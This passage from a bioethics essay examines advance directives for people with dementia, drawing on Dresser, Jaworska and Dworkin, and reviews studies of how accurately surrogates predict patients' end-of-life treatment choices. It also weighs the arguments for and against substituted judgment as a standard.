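Dresser therefore proposed a "present best interests" principle, under which the surrogate systematically assesses what the patient stands to gain or suffer now. Margo's surrogate would choose antibiotics, because they would restore her to a life she enjoys and she would lose nothing that she is able to care about.

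A Massachusetts case from 1980, *In re Spring*, shows what worried Dresser. Earle Spring was 78, senile and conscious, and needed dialysis. He sometimes resisted it, and staff had to sedate him heavily, but doctors thought he could live five more years with it. The court let his family stop the treatment because his wife and son said he would have wanted this. It had no clear evidence of his earlier wishes, and the press reported that he had told nurses he wanted to live. Dworkin would not have counted the decision as precedent autonomy either, because Spring had not decided whether he would want dialysis if he developed dementia.

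Dresser's principle rests on two premises. The first is that a decision made today can serve only the interests a patient has from today on. The second is that those interests depend on what she is now capable of caring about. Anyone who thinks we can act for a dead man's sake will see the sailor's boat as a counterexample to the first premise. The second has an awkward consequence for unconscious patients. If Brother Fox could no longer care about anything, he had no interest in having his refusal of the respirator respected. Dresser accepted this consequence. She criticised courts for attributing interests in privacy and dignity to patients who lack the capacities to have them, and wanted judges to discuss openly whether the interests of families and society should count.

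But she can reach her conclusion about Margo from a weaker claim that is easier to defend. On this weaker view, past values count, but less than a strong present interest in staying alive. Doctors should then respect Fox's refusal, because he had no present interest in staying alive, and they should treat Margo, because she does.

She also suggested that a person may change so radically that they are a different person by the time a decision is needed. If so, Margo's directive was written by someone else and has no authority over her. Dworkin accepted that many of his conclusions would fail if identity did not survive dementia. But the suggestion goes too far, since by the same reasoning Margo would no longer own her home or be her children's mother. The change in her interests is a safer basis for setting the directive aside. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser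 (2018) adds that people with dementia are people with disabilities, and argues that the duty to protect them supports limits on what a directive can control.

### Can someone with dementia still value things?

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepted much of Dworkin's framework but disagreed with his description of the patients. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she disputed his claims that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy.

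Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, having genuine values and acting on them. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may keep her values but lose the ability to act on them. She may be too confused to arrange a visit from her daughter, or to remember the last one, and still believe that family matters more than anything. Valuing something is more than wanting it. A person who values her family thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about them, and her self-respect may depend on how she treats them. She can value them in this way even if she cannot remember her past or survey her life as a whole. Jaworska describes patients who could not recall their past but volunteered for research or found meaning in helping in the kitchen.

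If critical interests get their special importance from valuing, then patients who can still value things have critical interests. A woman who once prized independence above everything may lose that commitment but still value her family, which gives her a strong interest in going on living. Jaworska also thinks that she keeps the most important part of autonomy, and that her surrogate should therefore help her act on the values she has now.

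It is hard to tell a value from a habit or a pleasure in someone who can explain very little. If Margo minds how her paintings turn out, or wants to be kind to her visitors, her present values count and she should have antibiotics. If she simply enjoys herself, Jaworska's 1999 argument does not apply to her, and Dworkin's conclusion could still hold. It is not clear which description fits her. Dworkin said he was discussing late-stage patients, but Hawkins thinks his examples look more like people in the middle stage.

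Jaworska later went further in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, arguing that even if a patient can no longer value anything, her interest in survival may outweigh her earlier interest in how her life story ends. A period of dementia can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life, while death takes away everything she still has. On this view, Margo should get antibiotics whether or not she can still value things.

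### Where past values belong

Dworkin counted Margo's past values among her best interests, so the conflict between her past values and her present contentment is not simply a conflict between substituted judgment and best interests. He and Dresser both asked what was best for her and reached opposite answers. A law requiring a surrogate to follow Margo's best interests therefore does not settle whether she should have antibiotics. The surrogate still has to decide whether something she no longer cares about can count among her interests.

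Hawkins argues that a carefully considered wish may be good evidence of what will benefit someone, but does not make the result a benefit. People often act on values they have thought about carefully and find afterwards that they are no better off. In her version of the case, Rupina understood Alzheimer's disease well, knew that some patients are content, and still refused treatment in advance because she disliked the thought of ending her life with dementia. Rupina is now mostly happy and has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. Hawkins concludes that antibiotics are best for Rupina, but accepts that a person may have the right to make a decision that is not good for her. She takes no position on whether doctors should give the antibiotics, because respect for the directive may still require them not to.

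If doctors withhold the antibiotics, it seems clearest for them to say that they are respecting a decision Margo made, even though this harms her, and not to tell her family that death is good for her. The case for withholding treatment then depends on precedent autonomy, and its strength should depend on whether she foresaw being happy. Rupina did foresee it, but someone who pictured only misery when she signed has made a much less informed decision.

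Conflicts between past values and present contentment are less common than the philosophical literature suggests. Hawkins notes that people with Alzheimer's disease are not usually content, and that many are often frightened or anxious. For them, earlier refusals of treatment and present suffering may both count against prolonging life.

### When the patient says she wants to live

Cantor, Choi and Young (2025), in *Dilemmas in Implementing Advance Directives of Patients with Advanced Dementia*, describe a hypothetical patient whose past values conflict with her present contentment. Lee, a former newspaper editor, wrote an advance directive refusing all life-saving treatment once she could no longer read and understand a newspaper. She no longer recognises her daughter, but she enjoys music and television. When she develops pneumonia and doctors tell her that a pill can save her, she says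 that she wants to keep living. Her daughter asks them to follow the directive.

Norman Cantor, a law professor, argues that doctors must follow Lee's directive. He says she can no longer change her mind, because she cannot reflect on what makes her life worthwhile. He points out that if a patient in her state had no directive and said she would rather die, doctors would not simply let her die. In his view, unconsidered remarks should not count for more because they favour life. A doctor who treats Lee may also be taking a legal risk. In 2022 a New York appeals court upheld a malpractice claim against a doctor who had given antibiotics to a patient with advanced dementia despite a clear directive.

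Cantor's comparison shows that Lee's remark is not a valid revocation. But doctors would treat the patient in that comparison, who says she would rather die, because treatment would be good for her, and the same reason favours treating Lee. Lee's remark and her enjoyment are evidence about her welfare even if she lacks the capacity to decide.

William Choi, who takes the other side in the article, argues that breaking a directive is a less serious wrong than causing the irreversible death of someone who wants to live. He also doubts that people without dementia accurately judge the lives of those who have it, citing research that found people with dementia rate their own quality of life higher than their caregivers do. A surrogate judging Lee's best interests may therefore underestimate how much she has to lose. Walsh writes in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of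 Advance Directives* that, in practice, clinicians tend to favour the preferences patients express after dementia has set in.

### Should best interests be a last resort for conscious patients?

Johnson and Cerminara reach a different conclusion after comparing American and British cases about patients who are awake but lack capacity, many of them minimally conscious. They argue that the courts in *Martin*, *Wendland* and *W v M* claimed to consider what the patient would have wanted but accepted only statements that matched the patient's exact condition. In effect, the courts required the patient to have already made the decision, which left no room for the inferences that substituted judgment is supposed to involve.

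Wisconsin's highest court went further in 1997, in the case of Edna M.F., a 71-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whose sister wanted to stop her tube feeding. The only evidence of Edna's wishes was her remark, about 30 years earlier, that she would rather die of cancer than lose her mind. Under the court's rule, stopping could be in a conscious patient's best interests only if she had clearly said that she wanted it in these circumstances. Johnson and Cerminara object that whether something is good for a person cannot depend on how precisely she once spoke about it. If it did, stopping treatment could never be in the interests of someone who had never been able to speak. This objection is convincing, and Lizbeth Young's case illustrates it well.

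English judges can weigh a patient's imprecise past remarks under the Mental Capacity Act's checklist, but the results have varied. In *M v N* (2015), a woman with multiple sclerosis had visited her parents, who had dementia, in their care home and told her daughter, "if I ever get like that shoot me!" The Court of Protection allowed her feeding to stop. Four years earlier, it had ruled that another woman, known as M, must stay on her feeding tube despite having made similar remarks. The court listed benefits and burdens in both cases, but the judge in *M v N* gave more weight to what the family said about the patient's character and values.

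Johnson and Cerminara think a patient's known values should decide the matter and that the English test is paternalistic because it lets a judge override them. They would therefore apply best interests only to patients whose preferences are "unknown and unknowable", with no earlier statements from which anyone could reasonably infer them. For everyone else, surrogates would use substituted judgment and courts would accept evidence that was close enough. When best interests does apply, they want the surrogate to ask whether a particular treatment does more harm than good, without assuming that longer life is either valuable or worthless to the patient.

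The proposal would help patients like Michael Martin, whose family had good evidence of his wishes, which a court refused to use. It works less well when the evidence is weak. Johnson and Cerminara regard Edna's remark as close enough to guide a decision, but it was one sentence, three decades old, and they acknowledge that people's values change over such a period. A surrogate who is not allowed to mention her welfare would have to rely on that sentence to decide whether she lives. In practice, the surrogate would probably decide what is good for her and describe it as her wish. *Conroy*'s limited-objective test allowed more candor, because a surrogate could combine weak evidence of the patient's wishes with evidence that treatment was a burden.

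Their argument does not resolve Margo's case either. They are concerned with the values a patient expressed while she had capacity, and they treat overriding those values as paternalism. Dresser and Jaworska would reply that doctors who let Margo die are also overriding a person who has interests, or even values, of her own. If the best-interests standard applied only to patients whose preferences nobody can know, Margo's directive would settle the matter, and her doctors would have no reason to ask whether she is happy.

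## How accurately do surrogates predict patients' choices?

The surveyor's son cannot check whether he is right about what his mother would want, because she is unconscious. Researchers therefore test surrogates' predictions on patients who still have capacity. In the standard experiment, the patient reads short descriptions of possible illnesses, such as a severe stroke or advanced dementia, and says which treatments they would want in each. The surrogate reads the same descriptions separately and predicts the patient's answers. Predictive accuracy is the share of these predictions that match what the patient said.

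The overall accuracy of 68% mentioned earlier (confidence interval 63% to 72%) comes from Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006). *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reviewed 16 studies, which put 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and surrogates who had already discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't.

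Surrogates were most accurate (79%) when the scenario left the patient in their current health and least accurate (58%) when it involved dementia or a stroke. This is unfortunate, because people with dementia or a severe stroke often need a surrogate, and people in their usual health mostly don't. Surrogates still tended to predict better than physicians did, so asking the mother's doctor instead of her son would probably not help.

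These percentages depend partly on how researchers score uncertainty. Patients could often answer "uncertain", and Shalowitz and colleagues counted that as accepting treatment. This makes practical sense because doctors usually treat a patient in an emergency unless someone refuses. But if a woman cannot decide about dialysis, her husband is scored as right if he predicts "yes" and wrong if he predicts "no", although he hasn't really misjudged her in either case.

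### Is 68% better than chance?

A surrogate can predict patients' choices better than a coin toss and still do worse than someone who knows nothing about the individual patients. A coin gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, but patients' answers seldom split evenly. If 90% of patients would refuse tube feeding in advanced dementia, anyone who answered "refuse" for every patient would be right 90% of the time. Surrogates are often said to do only modestly better than chance, which is fair if chance means a coin toss, but it doesn't show whether they beat the base rate of the most popular option, meaning the share of patients who choose it.

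Another paper called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013) gives enough detail to make this comparison. The researchers interviewed 200 pairs in the emergency department of the University of Michigan's hospital, each made up of a patient and a companion who acted as surrogate. The patients' average age was 46, and none had come in with a stroke. Patients and surrogates separately made choices about four imagined strokes. The first offered a choice between tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and no treatment. The surrogate's answer matched the patient's in 96% of pairs.

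Agreement was high mainly because nearly everyone said yes to the drug. Of the 200 patients, 195 wanted it, and 195 of the 200 surrogates said yes too. Both people said yes in 191 pairs and both said no in one, so 96% of the pairs agreed. If the researchers had shuffled the pairs so that each surrogate answered for a stranger, both would say yes in about 0.975 × 0.975 of the pairs and both would say no in about 0.025 × 0.025, for a total agreement of 95.1%. Knowing the patient therefore improved agreement by less than one percentage point out of a possible 4.9.

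Kappa expresses this as a fraction. It divides the improvement over chance agreement by the largest improvement that was possible:

κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18

Kappa is 1 when every pair agrees, 0 when the real pairs agree as often as shuffled pairs would, and negative when they agree less often. In this scenario, surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

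Patients' answers were more evenly split in the other three scenarios. In the second, the alternative to tPA was a procedure to remove the clot through the blood vessels, and in the third it was a clinical trial comparing tPA with an experimental treatment. The fourth offered a trial that would assign more patients to whichever treatment was doing better as results came in. The counts published by Bryant and colleagues also show how well someone would have scored by always giving the patients' more common answer.

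| Choice | Surrogates' accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the patients' more common answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| tPA or clot removal | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| tPA or standard trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| tPA or adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

The constant guess was more accurate than the surrogates in every scenario, and in the last one the surrogates did about as well as a coin toss. They did not seem to realise this. When asked to rate from 0 to 10 how certain they were that the patient had made the same choice, they gave an average of 7.5 for the adaptive trial.

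This comparison is a little unfair to surrogates. A wife in an emergency department does not know what most patients say about adaptive trials, so she would need survey data to make the constant guess. Algorithms that predict patients' choices are based on the idea of using such data. The constant guess is also wrong for everyone in the minority, so all five patients who did not want tPA would have received it.

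Bryant and colleagues think that kappa is misleading here. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, chance agreement is so high that a few mismatches can make kappa very small. They also report Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to lopsided answers, which was 0.96 for the first scenario. They have a point about precision, because with only five refusals, kappa would have changed a lot if one or two surrogates had answered differently.

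A hospital that wants to know how often surrogates' decisions will match patients' wishes can use the 96% figure. But we usually ask a relative rather than a stranger because the relative knows the patient, and 96% agreement is little evidence of that knowledge if strangers would have matched the patient's wishes 95% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the 68% in the 2006 review. If patients and surrogates each chose treatment half the time, shuffled pairs would agree in 50% of cases, and 68% agreement would give a kappa of 0.36. If 70% of each group chose the same option, shuffled pairs would agree in 58% of cases and kappa would fall to 0.24. If 80% did, shuffled pairs would agree in 68% of cases and kappa would be zero, so the surrogates would have shown no knowledge of the individual. We therefore can't tell from the average whether surrogates beat chance in this stricter sense.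 For that we need results from individual studies, and in later ones that report kappa, it is usually above zero but low.

### Has the figure held?

Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed research on how well surrogates know the wishes of people who have dementia or who are asked to imagine having it. Among studies that reported percentages, median accuracy was 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. This is close to the 2006 figure, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks because the two reviews share some studies and the median gives a study of 14 pairs the same weight as one of 2,750.

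Individual results vary a great deal. In a 2016 study by Dening, 60 surrogates averaged only 39% accuracy, and only 51% even for the patient's current health. In 2017, Bravo found that surrogates were 71% accurate for severe dementia but 36% accurate for a stroke, so accuracy is not always low for both of the conditions that scored worst in the 2006 review.

Some of the variation in reported accuracy comes from how unsure answers are scored. In Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, surrogates answered wrongly in 12% to 22% of cases, depending on the scenario, and said they were unsure in another 11% to 16%. Clayton and colleagues report these results as accuracy of 62% to 77%, counting every unsure answer as wrong. But a surrogate who admits to being unsure can ask other relatives or decide by the patient's best interests instead, which a confidently wrong surrogate will not do.

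Measured accuracy also depends on how many answers are possible. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland whose partners had also taken part. Respondents rated how important 11 aspects of the end of life were to their partner, such as not being a burden or choosing where to die, on a four-point scale from "very important" to "not important". On average, they matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of the 11 items, or 46%. When an answer only had to fall on the same side of the scale as the partner's, the average rose to 8.6, or 78%.

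Respondents to the Swiss survey also predicted their partners' answers to three questions about medical treatment, and got an average of 1.9 right, or 63%. One question was about someone who had lost capacity after an accident, stroke or heart attack and whom doctors thought unlikely to regain it. About 95% of respondents would want to forgo all life-prolonging measures in that situation, but only 81% correctly predicted their partner's answer. About 8% got it wrong, and the rest said they had no idea. Answers to the other two questions were more evenly split, with 63% wanting resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped in their current health and 59% willing to accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. Always guessing the majority's answer would have scored about 2.2 out of 3, better than the partners' average.

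More than 80% of these respondents believed that they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Out of three questions on treatment wishes, those who said they knew these wishes very well got about half a question more right, on average, than those who said they did not know them well. But up to 42% of those who thought they knew their partner's wishes were wrong on a given question, and the question about where to die had the most errors. Some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, in which case the true accuracy is lower.

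*End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* (Hara, Ajitomi and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 218 patients at one hospital with those of the relatives and friends they had named to speak for them. On 14 questions about what mattered to the patient, agreement ranged from 56% to 89% and kappa from 0.03 to 0.32. The lowest kappa was for being able to look after oneself. In all, 88% of patients said this was important to them, but only 65% of family members predicted that they would. The researchers had not validated their questionnaire, and when a patient had several family respondents, they counted an item as chosen if any of them chose it. That rule may have affected the agreement figures, but the gap between 88% and 65% does not depend on it.

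The 68% figure has therefore held up as a rough average for questions about treatment. It is much less useful for judging a particular surrogate, because accuracy varies so much with the condition, the wording and the people. For example, Parks found in 2011 that spouses predicted better than adult children, and that surrogates from families with little conflict predicted better than others. The surveyor's son is an adult child deciding about a stroke, so we might expect him to be right less than 68% of the time. But he has also heard his mother talk about dependence and watched her act on what she said, which many surrogates in these studies had not done.

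### Projection

One cause of error is that surrogates assume patients want what they themselves would want. In 2001, Fagerlin and colleagues asked surrogates for their own preferences and for their predictions of the patients' preferences. The predictions were closer to the surrogates' own preferences than to the patients'.

Projection is sometimes reasonable. A husband with no evidence about his wife's views may do well to start from his own, since couples often share a religion, a generation and a circle of friends. If the two would make the same choice 70% of the time, he will be right 70% of the time by giving his own answers. A respectable accuracy score may therefore reflect similarity more than knowledge. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) similarly warn, in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, that surrogates may rely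 on shared background rather than knowledge of the patient. Projection fails when the two people would choose differently, which is when the patient most needs the surrogate to set their own views aside.

Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, found the same habit in a nationally representative survey of 6,109 American adults. Respondents read short descriptions of hospital patients and chose between life-extending care and comfort care. The researchers randomly varied whether the patient had dementia and what the patient had said in advance, which makes it easier to see how each detail affected people's choices. When the patient's wishes were unclear, respondents were more likely to choose the treatment they would have wanted themselves. The patients were invented, so respondents had no shared history to draw on,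 and real relatives might project less.

Respondents could also explain their choices in their own words, and 3,931 did. *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices* (2025) analyzes these explanations. Many people said they had based their decisions on their own experience or values. A 31-year-old man wrote that he would choose comfort care if he were confined to bed for the rest of his life. Another respondent gave her mother's Alzheimer's disease as her reason for refusing invasive treatment. The researchers coded the first 200 answers by hand and used ChatGPT-4o to apply their scheme to the rest, then checked its quotations and word counts against the original text. The analysis shows what kinds of reasons people give, but not how many gave each one. People who left an explanation were older and better educated than those who did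 not.

Experience of serious illness can make surrogates more likely to project their own wishes onto the patient. In Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, which Clayton and colleagues include in their review, the odds of predicting the patient's answer correctly were less than half as high for surrogates who had experience of life-sustaining treatment as for those without it. A daughter who watched her father die on a ventilator may find it hard to imagine that her mother would want one. The study was observational, so other differences between the two groups could explain the result.

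In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) asked 12 older British couples to decide about treatments with different chances of success, once for themselves and once for their partner, and then interviewed them. Nearly all the participants said they had tried to do what their partner would want. When they were unsure what that was, they thought about past experiences or went through the reasoning they had used for themselves. This suggests that surrogates project mostly because they don't know what the patient would want, rather than to impose their own values. The finding is tentative because the study had only 24 participants.

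### Errors in one direction

Several studies have found that surrogates do not err equally often toward too much treatment and too little. In the British study, participants accepted treatment for their partner at odds of success about nine percentage points lower, on average, than they would have accepted for themselves. They explained that they wanted to give their partner a better chance of living. Their decisions differed more from their partner's own when failed treatment would leave the partner bedbound or unaware than when it would mean death.

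The Japanese families erred in the same direction. About 52% of family members predicted that living longer was important to the patient, but only 37% of patients said it was. Family members underestimated how much patients worried about being a burden on the family. While 74% of patients called this important, 52% of family members predicted it. American studies of people with dementia have also found that surrogates underestimate this concern.

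Relatives may find it hard to believe that someone they would gladly care for would rather die than need that care. But surrogates do not always lean towards treatment. In the Michigan study, they more often turned down the standard trial for a patient who wanted to join it (34 pairs) than accepted it for one who did not (18 pairs). They erred towards the established treatment, so they may have been cautious rather than in favour of treatment. A correction that assumed relatives always want too much treatment would make some decisions worse.

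### Patients who change their minds

A surrogate's prediction can also be wrong because the patient's answer changes. Auriemma and colleagues reviewed studies that had asked people about end-of-life care more than once, and concluded in 2014 that most preferences stayed the same but a substantial minority changed. In the standard experiment, the patient and surrogate usually answer at about the same time, so changes of mind over several years cannot explain many of the errors. Short-term wavering can, because someone who finds a question difficult may answer yes today and no next week, and no surrogate could reliably match those answers.

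We can estimate how much unstable answers limit surrogates' accuracy. Suppose patients have a settled view but sometimes give an answer that departs from it, independently on each occasion, and two answers to the same question agree 80% of the time. Each answer would then depart from the settled view about 11% of the time, so a surrogate who knew every patient's settled view perfectly would score about 89%. A surrogate's 68% should therefore be compared with a maximum below 100%, though on these assumptions unstable answers would account for only about a third of the errors.

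In real decisions, change over time matters more. The surveyor made her remark about the nursing home when her sister was alive, and her view may have softened since. Her son cannot know unless she told him. People can also lose touch with each other's views during a long illness. In Reamy's 2013 study of 198 people with dementia and their carers, the pairs agreed slightly less each year about what mattered to the person with dementia as the disease progressed.

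### Does talking about it help?

Surveys suggest that surrogates predict more accurately when they have talked with the patient about end-of-life care. In Sulmasy's 1998 study, surrogates who had done so in detail had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly. In the Japanese study, pairs who had discussed such matters disagreed on a median of 6 out of 20 items, compared with 7 for pairs who had not. But families that talk about dying may also be closer or more alike in other ways, so these comparisons cannot show that the conversations improved the predictions.

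Trials can test whether conversations improve accuracy because they assign them at random, and their results are much less encouraging. In the trial by Ditto and colleagues, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes predicted 71% of answers correctly, compared with 74% for those who had not. In Matheis-Kraft's 1997 study of 60 pairs, some surrogates listened while the patient discussed their values with a member of the research team. The two groups scored 58% and 64%, and reviewers have read the study in opposite ways. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement from discussion, while Clayton and colleagues list the surrogates who listened as the more accurate group. With so few pairs, a six-point gap in either direction could easily be chance.

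In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022) tried a more thorough conversation. They recruited palliative care patients at a Portuguese hospital, each with a caregiver the patient had named as surrogate. Patients filled in the official Portuguese advance directive form, which has 12 yes-or-no statements about treatments such as resuscitation, tube feeding and blood transfusion. Caregivers filled it in separately, answering for the patient. The researchers then randomly assigned the pairs to one of two kinds of meeting with a palliative care doctor, each lasting 40 to 50 minutes. In one, the doctor went through the patient's answers with both of them. In the other, the doctor discussed the patient's symptoms and did not mention the form. A month later, the caregivers filled it in again.

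Agreement rose on 8 of the 12 statements among the 29 pairs who had discussed the form and on 3 of 12 among the 29 who had not. Average agreement across all the statements rose from about 70% to 76% in the first group and fell from 72% to 69% in the second. The largest gain was on tube feeding, where agreement rose from 59% to 76%, and the kappa for resuscitation rose from 0.37 to 0.61. None of the changes was statistically significant. Counting how many statements improved makes the result look stronger than it is, because the same 29 caregivers answered all 12 and one attentive caregiver could have raised agreement on several of them.

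Martins and colleagues believe that a larger trial might confirm the benefit. They may be right, since an improvement of six points would be worth having and this trial was too small to detect it reliably. But the benefit might be hard to deliver, because for many patients the conversation would have come too late. Of 295 patients assessed, 235 did not enter the trial, 157 of them because of cognitive impairment.

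In a 2009 study, Volandes showed some surrogates a video of a patient with advanced dementia and gave others only a spoken description. All eight surrogates who saw the video correctly predicted their own patient's choice, compared with two of the six who heard only the description. The groups were small, and patients and surrogates were choosing between only three general approaches to care, which is easier than predicting a series of separate treatments. Using a video is still sensible, because two people who picture different conditions when they read "advanced dementia" will give different answers even if they know each other well.

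Written directives and conversations may also help in ways these trials cannot measure. In Moorman's data, patients who had discussed their preferences with someone had surrogates who were less often unsure, but no kind of planning made the surrogates' definite answers more accurate. Planning could therefore make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate, and whether that is a benefit depends on how accurate they were to begin with.

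### What hypothetical scenarios leave out

A chapter summarized in American Bar Foundation (2014) compares these experiments to the *Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers. According to the chapter, researchers' interest in who "gets it right" has distracted them from how surrogates really decide. The game assumes that patients have knowable preferences, that surrogates have adequate information and that, in the summary's words, "time stands still".

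The objection about information is the most serious, because the experiments treat the patient's questionnaire answers as correct. If the bus driver who believed that nobody ever comes off a ventilator had taken part, she would have refused one in every scenario. If her husband had predicted that she would accept one after a doctor explained that she would need it for three weeks, the researchers would have marked him wrong, even though he might have been right about her informed choice. The experiments measure how well surrogates predict a patient's present answer to a brief description. If surrogates should instead predict an informed choice, or what the patient's values support, the accuracy scores are only indirect evidence of how well they do it.

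Real surrogates also usually have time to learn more. Over several days they may talk to doctors and relatives, see how the patient responds to treatment, and remember a conversation they did not think of at first. They can also agree to try a treatment and stop if it fails, which a yes-or-no question does not allow. But they are frightened and tired, and they will have to live with the result. Hypothetical studies cannot show whether accuracy at the bedside is higher or lower than 68%, and nobody can measure it directly because the patients cannot say what they would choose.

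The studies also give all errors equal weight. Wrongly predicting that a patient would accept an antibiotic counts the same as wrongly predicting that they would refuse a ventilator. By the reasoning courts applied in *Cruzan*, the second mistake may be far worse. A surrogate who is 75% accurate but errs mostly by refusing wanted treatment could do more harm than one who is 65% accurate but errs mostly by accepting unwanted treatment.

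Finally, people who know or have predicted what someone wants do not always choose it for them. Batteux and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people predicted that someone else shared their attitude to risk, then chose more cautiously for that person than for themselves. In the American survey, reported in NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*, some respondents read that an incapacitated 85-year-old had clearly said what they wanted, so there was nothing to predict. When the patient had asked for life-extending care, 92% of respondents supported it for a patient without dementia, but only 68% did for a patient with dementia. When the patient had asked for comfort care, 23% still chose life-extending care for a patient without dementia, and 11% did for a patient with it. An experiment that scored only predictions would not detect that nearly a third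 of respondents would have refused a person with dementia the life-extending care that person had asked for.

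## Does surrogates' inaccuracy defeat substituted judgment?

Surrogates misjudge what patients want in about a third of cases, and on some questions they do worse than someone who always gives the most common answer. Critics of substituted judgment draw a strong conclusion from this record:

1. The reason to decide as the patient would have chosen is that doing so extends the patient's autonomy beyond the loss of capacity.
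2. A surrogate's decision extends the patient's autonomy only if the surrogate can predict the patient's choice well.
3. Surrogates do not predict patients' choices well.
4. Substituted judgment therefore lacks the justification that its defenders claim for it.

Torke, Alexander and Lantos argue in *Substituted Judgment* (2008) that the evidence undermines the moral basis of the standard. They call the standard's flaws insurmountable and want doctors and bioethicists to consider other approaches.

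The argument depends on how accurate a prediction must be, which varies with the decision. By the calculation used for *Cruzan*, stopping life support is better than continuing it when the odds that the patient would have refused it, *p* / (1 − *p*), exceed *S* / *C*, where *S* is the harm of wrongly stopping and *C* is the harm of wrongly continuing. Suppose a daughter predicts that her father would refuse a ventilator, and his doctors know nothing else about his wishes. If they assume she is as accurate as the average surrogate, *p* is 0.68 and the odds are 0.68 / 0.32, or about 2.1. Stopping is then better only if wrongly ending his life would be less than about 2.1 times as bad as wrongly prolonging it. At 58%, the average accuracy for dementia and stroke, the limit falls to about 1.4.

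These figures are rough, because a surrogate's overall accuracy is not the same as the chance that a predicted refusal is right. But they suggest that a relative's unsupported prediction is too weak to justify letting a patient with a real prospect of recovery die. It is good enough for choosing between two similar treatments, where either mistake is about equally bad and any accuracy over 50% helps.

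### What would replace it?

Torke and her co-authors suggest two alternatives, one of which is a best interests standard that uses community norms to limit what a surrogate may decide. Norman Cantor, the law professor who would enforce Lee's directive, had made a related proposal in 1996 for dying patients who once had capacity but left no instructions. Under his "constructive preference" standard, researchers would collect data on what competent people prefer, and any strong consensus would become the default, except for patients whose own values departed from it. The New Jersey court had done something similar for Karen Quinlan, but without data.

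A default of this kind would often be right. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, cite a national survey in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. But the default would be wrong for the other quarter unless someone, usually a relative, spoke up for them.

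Relatives are not good at recognising when a patient's wishes are unusual. In the Michigan study of imagined strokes, letting relatives override the default of giving a clot-dissolving drug would have spared one patient who didn't want it but denied it to four who did. An exception to the default should therefore require evidence from the patient's own life, such as a repeated statement, and not just a relative's prediction.

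Many decisions also have no consensus to follow. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) recruited 64 Swiss families and picked one member of each at random to play the patient. The patients imagined eight states of health and said whether, in each one, they would want treatment for three life-threatening complications. For example, they said whether they would want antibiotics for pneumonia in a persistent vegetative state. In 8 of the 24 combinations, more than two-thirds of patients wanted treatment, and in another 8 more than two-thirds refused it. The remaining 8 had no such majority, so Cantor's default would leave at least a third of the combinations undecided. Relatives were also least accurate in these 8, predicting the patient's choice about 60% of the time.

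The other alternative is a narrative approach, in which the surrogate draws on the story of the patient's life and attends to the patient's dignity and individuality rather than autonomy. This seems easier for families, who may know a great deal about someone's life but nothing about their views on dialysis. Hammami and colleagues tested how well relatives know each other's priorities. They asked 90 pairs of relatives at a Saudi hospital to rank 47 statements about the end of life in order of priority, once for themselves and once as they thought the other person would. The predicted rankings correlated at 0.42 with the other person's real ranking and at 0.68 with the predictor's own. Controlling for the predictor's own ranking reduced the first correlation to 0.26.

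Most of these people were young and healthy, and an elderly couple who had been through illness together might do better. Even so, surrogates seem to project their own priorities onto a life story much as they do onto a treatment decision. This is a problem for the narrative approach even if, as a defender could say, its purpose is to honour the patient and not to predict anything, because a story that gets the patient's priorities wrong is a poor way to honour them.

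### Would anyone else do better?

A common reply to the critics is that relatives are the best predictors available. As Brock noted in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, nobody has shown that doctors, or lawyers appointed as guardians, know patients' wishes better. It also doesn't seem to matter much which relative decides. In the Swiss families, the person the patient had chosen was right 68% of the time, the person Swiss law would have appointed 70%, and a relative picked at random 67%. A joint answer reached through family discussion was right 71% of the time, and a majority vote 72%. These differences are too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

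This reply gives hospitals a reason to ask a relative before a stranger. It doesn't answer critics who think nobody should guess what a patient would want. It also compares relatives only with other people, and a statistical rule might predict better than any of them.

Another reply is that judging best interests also requires knowledge of the patient. On Lady Hale's reading of the English test, doctors had to ask what quality of life David James himself would have found worthwhile. A surrogate who wrongly believes that living longer matters to the patient, as many of the Japanese family members did, will misjudge her interests as well as her choice. The reply is right about cases that depend on the patient's values, but it does not apply to someone like Lizbeth Young, whose feeding tube was plainly harming her.

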